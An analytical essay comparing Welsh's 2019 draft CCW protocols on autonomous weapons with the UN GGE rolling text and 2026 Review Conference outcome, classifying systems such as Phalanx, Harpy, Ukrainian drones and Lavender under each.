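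Article 4 of both drafts forbids fully autonomous weapons, weapons that define their own targeting criteria, and weapons that activate themselves. Draft A also forbids a weapon to engage a target until a Responsible Officer confirms the decision "with a positive act". It exempts anti-tank and anti-ship mines, acoustic torpedoes, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It also lets close-in defences fire by themselves when attacks come too fast for effective human control, provided an officer can monitor them and abort. Draft B has no confirmation rule and no exemptions.

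Welsh lists nine examples of what this would mean:

| Weapon | Functions it performs by itself | Role | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval and anti-tank mines | Select, engage | Defensive | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Fire and forget" torpedo | Engage | Offensive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loitering missile, such as Harpy | Select, engage | Offensive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Close-in defences, such as Phalanx and Aegis | Select, engage | Defensive | Allowed | Allowed |
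| "Arkin drone" | Select, engage | Offensive | Banned | Allowed |
| Kalashnikov autonomous tank | Select, engage | Offensive | Banned | Allowed |
| Taranis, a British stealth drone, if given onboard autonomy | Select, engage | Offensive | Banned | Allowed |
| Future rule-following system | Select, engage | Offensive | Banned | Allowed |
| Future rule-initiating system | Define, select, engage | Offensive | Banned | Banned |

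### Four weapons under both drafts

An anti-tank mine selects and engages targets by itself, but people have decided what sets it off. Draft A does not apply to it. Under Draft B, an army may use it only after an officer takes responsibility for it.

Phalanx would break Draft A's confirmation rule without the exemption for close-in defences. The exemption is a little odd, because it covers situations too fast for effective human control yet relies on a human to intervene. AIV and CAVV explain that the crew of such a system may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can shut the system down afterwards. Draft B permits Phalanx with or without an abort button.

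The two drafts disagree about the "Arkin drone". Welsh does not describe it, but the name presumably refers to Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor". In the version that HuffPost's *Killer Robot Remix* discusses, the machine finds a target, and separate software then compares the proposed attack with the rules of engagement and IHL. If the attack is illegal, the robot does not fire. Draft A bans this drone however well the governor works, because no person confirms the attack. It would allow the same drone with a "Confirm" button added. Draft B permits the drone without the button, as long as an officer has approved the classes of target.

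Both drafts ban rule-initiating systems, future weapons that would choose for themselves what kinds of things to attack. Welsh contrasts these with rule-following systems, which pursue goals that people have set and apply targeting rules and limits that people have approved. He imagines a stealthy, radio-silent aircraft whose rules of engagement come from a "strategic AI". The aircraft still counts as rule-following if people can read and approve the rules before take-off. A rule-initiating system might instead find its rules in training data, where nobody can inspect them, or adopt goals hostile to people. Welsh finds it hard to see how command responsibility could work for such a machine, and thinks existing law arguably forbids it. He also cannot see why a state would build a weapon that might conclude the world is better off without that state.

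Welsh does not object to weapons that learn. He thinks a weapon could learn new tactics within legal limits, just as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, found superhuman moves without ever breaking the rules of Go. But nobody has a test for whether an attack is proportionate that compares to the few lines of code that can determine whether a Go move is legal, so a weapon can't just choose from a list of lawful moves. Elsewhere in the paper, Welsh is more cautious about machine learning. He admits that the demand for understandable targeting rules poses "deep challenges" for it and hopes that future research will meet them.

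### Problems with the wording

Welsh does not raise the problems that follow. They come from reading his articles strictly and comparing them with his own explanation and examples. (There are also plain slips: Draft A refers to exemptions in an Article 6, though they are in Article 5, and the conclusion gives the existing protocol on blinding lasers the number VI instead of IV.)

An anti-tank mine is an autonomous weapon under Article 2, so Article 3 requires logs of its targeting data. But an ordinary mine has a simple fuse and no memory, and it destroys itself when it works. Draft A avoids this problem by exempting mines from the whole protocol. Draft B has no exemption, and although Welsh lists mines as allowed under it, its wording seems to outlaw any mine that keeps no logs. A lawyer might answer that a simple fuse uses no timestamped data, so there is nothing to record, but Article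 3 also requires that the logs can be inspected. Welsh says that Draft B does not seek to ban any existing system, and that is his intention, but the text may still ban ordinary mines. Copying Draft A's exemption into Draft B would solve this.

Welsh's rationale for Draft A conflicts with the draft's text. In the rationale, he says the draft prohibits a weapon that selects and engages without a human if "there is no possibility of human intervention", so an attack drone with an abort button would be legal. But Article 4(3) requires a positive act of confirmation, which would make the same drone illegal. The article is probably the better guide, because Phalanx would not need an exemption if an abort button were enough. Even under the article, pressing a button when it lights up, with no other information, would satisfy Draft A, though AIV and CAVV say this is definitely not meaningful human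 control.

Draft A might also ban more existing weapons than Welsh's list suggests. AIV and CAVV describe the Brimstone anti-tank missile as sharing most of Harpy's characteristics. Brimstone is neither an acoustic torpedo nor an anti-radiation missile, so the exemptions don't cover it. Its flight may be too short to meet Welsh's definition of autonomy, which requires operating for a "protracted period", but he doesn't say how long that is.

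Both drafts prohibit "autonomy in the function of defining targeting criteria", but Welsh's rationale accepts target classes that a machine has generated and people have reviewed. These positions are arguably consistent, because a machine that proposes a class and waits for approval is not free of external human control and so is not autonomous in Welsh's sense. A treaty should make this explicit. Otherwise, one government could read the article as banning machine-generated rules and another could read it as permitting them.

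Welsh's distinction between defining and selecting targets works well for rules that people write down, but much less well for a weapon that has learned from photographs what a tank looks like. An officer has approved the class "enemy tanks", but if the network has really learned to recognise tracks in mud, it will attack tractors. The target then depends in practice on the training, even though the officer defined it on paper.

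The protocol makes the Responsible Officer accountable but names no offence or penalty, and does not say whether an honest mistake is a defence. The officer needs only to "be satisfied" that the weapon can obey the law, and a careless officer may be satisfied easily. Naming an accountable officer gives investigators a useful starting point, but does not by itself create the new law that Welsh's view of accountability needs. Draft B also does not require that anyone be able to switch the weapon off after launch, so an officer could remain accountable for a weapon that nobody can recall. Yet in his rationale, Welsh mentions deactivation by people monitoring the weapon as a form of control.

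### Does Draft B ban anything that matters?

Welsh says that, as far as he knows, no existing weapon is fully autonomous in his sense. Draft B therefore bans only a type of weapon that nobody has, and permits every other weapon on his list, including the Kalashnikov tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, call the Dutch concept, a similar rule, "overly permissive". They grant that planning may provide some control when an army attacks a known target at a mapped position, but say it provides little when a weapon loiters for a long time in search of targets, because civilians may arrive after the launch. They also cite the International Committee of the Red Cross's objection that control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what IHL requires.

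Amoroso and Tamburrini would replace any uniform rule with five levels of human control. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person approves it. At the fourth, a program attacks unless a person stops it, and at the fifth, it attacks with no human involvement after activation. They want the first two levels by default, with agreed exceptions such as the fourth level for Phalanx. Draft A is laxer than their default because it lets the machine select the target and requires a person only to approve. Draft B allows the fifth level, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control. They call that level "full autonomy", whereas Welsh would score its autonomy at two-thirds.

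Draft B would require somebody to keep logs, understand the targets and accept responsibility before activation, even for weapons that armies already have. These duties would apply to the Kalashnikov tank as much as to Phalanx. Welsh also thinks Draft B is more likely to be adopted, since the CCW decides by consensus and Draft A would take away weapons that some states want. He suspects that many people would "bitterly oppose" his radio-silent aircraft, but that states seeking to stay in the top tier of air power may insist on keeping it legal. That is a plausible reading of their interests, though it means states will accept Draft B because it places little burden on them.

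A ban on a weapon that does not yet exist can still be worthwhile. Mines Action Canada (2018), which was urging governments to act, noted that they had already agreed a pre-emptive protocol on blinding lasers. But armies had prototypes of those lasers and some reason to want them, whereas Welsh doubts that any state has an interest in a rule-initiating weapon. AIV and CAVV also thought it unlikely that a state would want one, and were more worried that increasingly complex systems might lead to an unplanned loss of human control. If that is the danger, Draft B's most useful clause may be the one that requires an officer to understand the targeting rules, because it would apply long before anyone built a rule-initiating weapon.

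Welsh expected a finished protocol to be much longer. He thought the protocol on landmines, which has 14 articles and a technical annex, was a better model for length than the one on blinding lasers, which has four. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) also recommends the convention's history as a guide. Welsh suggested clauses on transfers, compliance and technical cooperation, and others on range and payload to deal with autonomous weapons of mass destruction. A payload clause might restrict the tiny quadcopters that Stuart Russell fears. As it stands, Draft B would let an army release a million of them against enemy soldiers if one officer had approved the target class and was satisfied the attack could be lawful.

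## How do Welsh's drafts compare with the UN talks and the weapons of 2026?

Welsh presented his drafts in January 2019. The GGE took over seven more years to agree on its own text, and the participating states still haven't decided whether the text should become law.

### From principles to a draft text

In 2019 the GGE adopted guiding principles, most of which it had affirmed the year before. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*, they include that IHL applies to all weapons systems and that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. The one new principle was that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. Both of Welsh's drafts are compatible with these principles, but so is almost any other position in the debate.

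Eleven states, most of them Latin American, submitted a full treaty text, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). Welsh had used the same number for his own protocol, but it was the next one free, and nothing in the states' text indicates that they drew on his work. The states defined meaningful human control partly as operators' ability to supervise a weapon effectively and to deactivate it or abort its operation, which Draft B does not require. They also wanted states to register and track autonomous weapons, so that developers and manufacturers could be held accountable as well as commanders.

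Their main prohibition has a drafting problem. It covers weapons that are designed to attack outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL. Read literally, it would allow a weapon outside meaningful human control as long as its use complied with IHL, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

The GGE did not adopt this draft. In 2023 the CCW parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The result could become a treaty or a set of guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiations based on that text.

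### The rolling text beside Draft B

The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, covers most of the same ground as Draft B:

| Point | Draft B | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Autonomy in defining, selecting or engaging targets | Identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention |
| Prohibited | Weapons that define their own target classes or activate themselves | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit; attacks on civilians |
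| Human control | An officer must understand the target classes before activation | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks |
| Accountability | A Responsible Officer | States and individuals, through a responsible chain of command |
| Record-keeping | Logs that reviewers can audit | No logs, but states must have ways to investigate incidents |
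| Weapons aimed at people | Allowed | No explicit ban, but states should restrict use to "military objects" |

The definitions overlap a good deal. Under the rolling text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set its target parameters, so both texts cover Phalanx and Harpy. They also cover weapons that injure without killing. A fire-and-forget torpedo, which does nothing by itself except engage its target, falls under Draft B but not the rolling text.

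Welsh's drafts and the rolling text differ more in what they prohibit. The rolling text mostly restates existing law or applies it to autonomous weapons. Welsh left distinction and proportionality out of his drafts because existing law already covers them, and he used his few clauses for a new rule about who defines the target. Under the rolling text, states "should" ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This addresses much the same danger as Welsh's ban on rule-initiating weapons, but it is a recommendation rather than a ban.

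On human control, the rolling text is much closer to Draft B than to Draft A, because neither it nor Draft B requires a person to approve each attack. Both rely on what people do in the wider loop, before the weapon sets off. There is no evidence that the GGE took this from Welsh. The wider loop was a Dutch idea and the chair was Dutch, and the major powers were unlikely to accept Draft A's rule anyway. But the rolling text includes more controls within that loop than Draft B does. Under it, states should limit how long and over what area a weapon operates and how many targets it may attack, and should ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

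Draft B is stricter about records. A later version of the GGE's text, the draft report of July 2026, did require traceability and explainability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC called that version a strong basis for a treaty but had two complaints about it.

The first complaint was that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second was that the draft no longer restricted targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be civilian again by the time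 the weapon strikes. Both complaints also apply to Draft B, which lets an officer approve people or buses as a target class if satisfied that the attacks can be lawful.

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after a difficult final week. The UN's disarmament office lists the chair's new suggestions for the paragraph defining the weapons, dated the first day of that session (UNODA, 2026). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), which discusses the definition that emerged, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

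Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on other changes. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Dropping design and development brought the text closer to Draft B, whose first article covers only the use of weapons, although the loss of traceability moved it further from Draft B's audit rule.

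### "Negotiate" or "elaborate"

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what to do with the GGE's report. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the convention. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that its own count had risen to 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but news agencies also reported that a majority of states wanted binding rules.

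*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States preferred something like guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law (IHL) already governs the conduct of war. Russia, India and Turkey supported the United States.

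At a preparatory meeting in September, the Russian delegate had said he saw no convincing argument for "any preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of the meeting. He accepted human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

The fullest account of the last night comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus,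 an instrument".

In *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, confirmed afterwards that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", but he did not name them. The work will continue until 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that states made no commitment to binding rules. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any one party can prevent that.

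### Was Welsh right about consensus?

Welsh predicted only that Draft B "may be more likely to achieve the consensus" that the CCW requires. Nobody submitted Draft B in Geneva or put it to a vote, so the talks are an indirect test of his prediction.

Welsh's comparison of his two drafts has held up fairly well. The text that won consensus in September 2026 contains no general rule that a person must confirm each attack, and Russia and the United States seem very unlikely to accept one.

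But Welsh also seems to have assumed that states would accept a binding treaty if it left their existing weapons alone, and the evidence is against this. Russia refused even to "negotiate" an instrument whose legal force was still undecided. Its objection to "preventive" restrictions also applies to Draft B, which would ban weapons that nobody has built. Draft B's logs would probably have met resistance too, because the GGE had to remove much vaguer language about traceability to get its report adopted.

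Cautious drafting was therefore not enough to secure agreement. A government that wants no limits on its autonomous weapons has reason to refuse any binding text, even one that restricts little now, because later meetings could add to it. Welsh may still prove right if the parties agree on a mild protocol by 2028.

### What the drones did

Welsh's 2019 drafts are the latest of his main texts on autonomous weapons, and they predate the weapons that now dominate the debate. In a 2025 interview he said that AI should simply comply with the law, but he was talking about AI in general rather than weapons.

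Reports of autonomous weapons in combat often leave out what the machine did by itself, which is the detail that matters most for Welsh's scheme. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few instances, though not widely. Many so-called AI drones in Ukraine do less than that. A pilot watches a video feed and marks a target, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. People define and select the target, and the machine only completes the engagement.

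Operation Spiderweb is a well-known example. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and attacked the bombers there. By the SBU's account, operators controlled the drones remotely, but some drones lost their signal. Software then flew those drones along a planned route and set off the warhead when they reached the designated aircraft. The SBU had an interest in making its technology sound impressive, but if the account is accurate, the classification is fairly simple:

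- **Functions:** people defined the class (bombers) and designated the targets. After the signal failed, the drone engaged by itself. On Welsh's scale it was one-third autonomous.
- **Draft A:** probably legal if an officer had confirmed the attack on a particular aircraft before the link failed. If the software chose which bomber to hit, the attack would break the confirmation rule, and Draft A has no exemption for drones.
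- **Draft B:** legal in either case, provided that an officer had taken responsibility and the drone's logs survived.

The condition about logs is hard to meet because a drone that explodes destroys any record it has not already transmitted, and these drones had lost their link. As with Brimstone, the flight might also be too short to count as autonomous under Welsh's definition, in which case neither draft would apply.

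Reports from June 2026 of autonomous drones killing Russian soldiers raise a more serious question, because the targets were people. If a pilot marked each soldier and the software only guided the drone in, the result is the same as for the bombers. If officers set the drones to attack soldiers in a certain area and the software found them, the drones selected and engaged targets by themselves, as Harpy does with radars. Draft A would ban that and Draft B would allow it. The drones would not be "fully autonomous" in Welsh's sense in either scenario, since people had decided that enemy soldiers were the target.

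### Is approving the target class enough?

Under Draft B, the main safeguard in such an attack is the officer who approves the class in advance. If a trained network recognises the targets, the officer can't read the pattern it has learned, but could still look at how often the network makes mistakes.

To judge how often a weapon will pick the wrong targets, an officer needs to know where it will be used as well as its error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 100 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 95 tanks and probably no civilian vehicles. If the officer approved the same target class and software for an area with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out nine or ten tanks and about ten civilian vehicles, so roughly half of its targets would be wrong.

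For this reason, the rolling text's limits on area, duration and number of attacks are useful. They let a commander keep the weapon where its errors will be rare, and cap the damage if that judgement is wrong. Draft B contains none of these limits. A conscientious officer might insist on them anyway, but a treaty shouldn't depend on that. Advance approval could be adequate control over attacks on tanks or radars if there are test results from realistic conditions and firm limits on where the weapon may go. It is much less convincing for attacks on people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded after the officer has approved the attack.

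### Software that only recommends

Some of the most consequential military AI is used for decision support. These systems analyse intelligence and recommend targets, which people then attack with ordinary weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites a March 2026 Bloomberg report on the US military's reliance on AI to speed up its operations in Iran, and an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 into Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza.

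Lavender gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be militants. Intelligence officers told +972 in 2024 that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

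If the officers' account is right, Lavender performed much of two of Welsh's three functions. It learned from examples how militants appear in the data, which is close to defining a target class, and then picked out individuals who matched. Yet neither of Welsh's drafts would cover it. They regulate weapons systems, and Lavender is not a weapon. They also define autonomy as operating without human control, and a person approved each name. The rolling text would not cover it either, because it applies only to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

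Extending Draft A's confirmation rule to such software would change little, because an operator could comply by spending 20 seconds on a target and clicking to approve it. A Harpy searching for radars over open sea may put far fewer civilians at risk than such software does, even though no one confirms its targets.

Welsh's three functions are still a useful way to describe such a system, but the drafts address only whether a person took part in each function. They would also need to address what information that person had, how much time they had to check it, and how often people rejected the machine's recommendations. If Welsh's audit rule covered recommendation software as well as weapons, investigators could compare what the machine proposed with what people approved, and see whether anyone had really been deciding.
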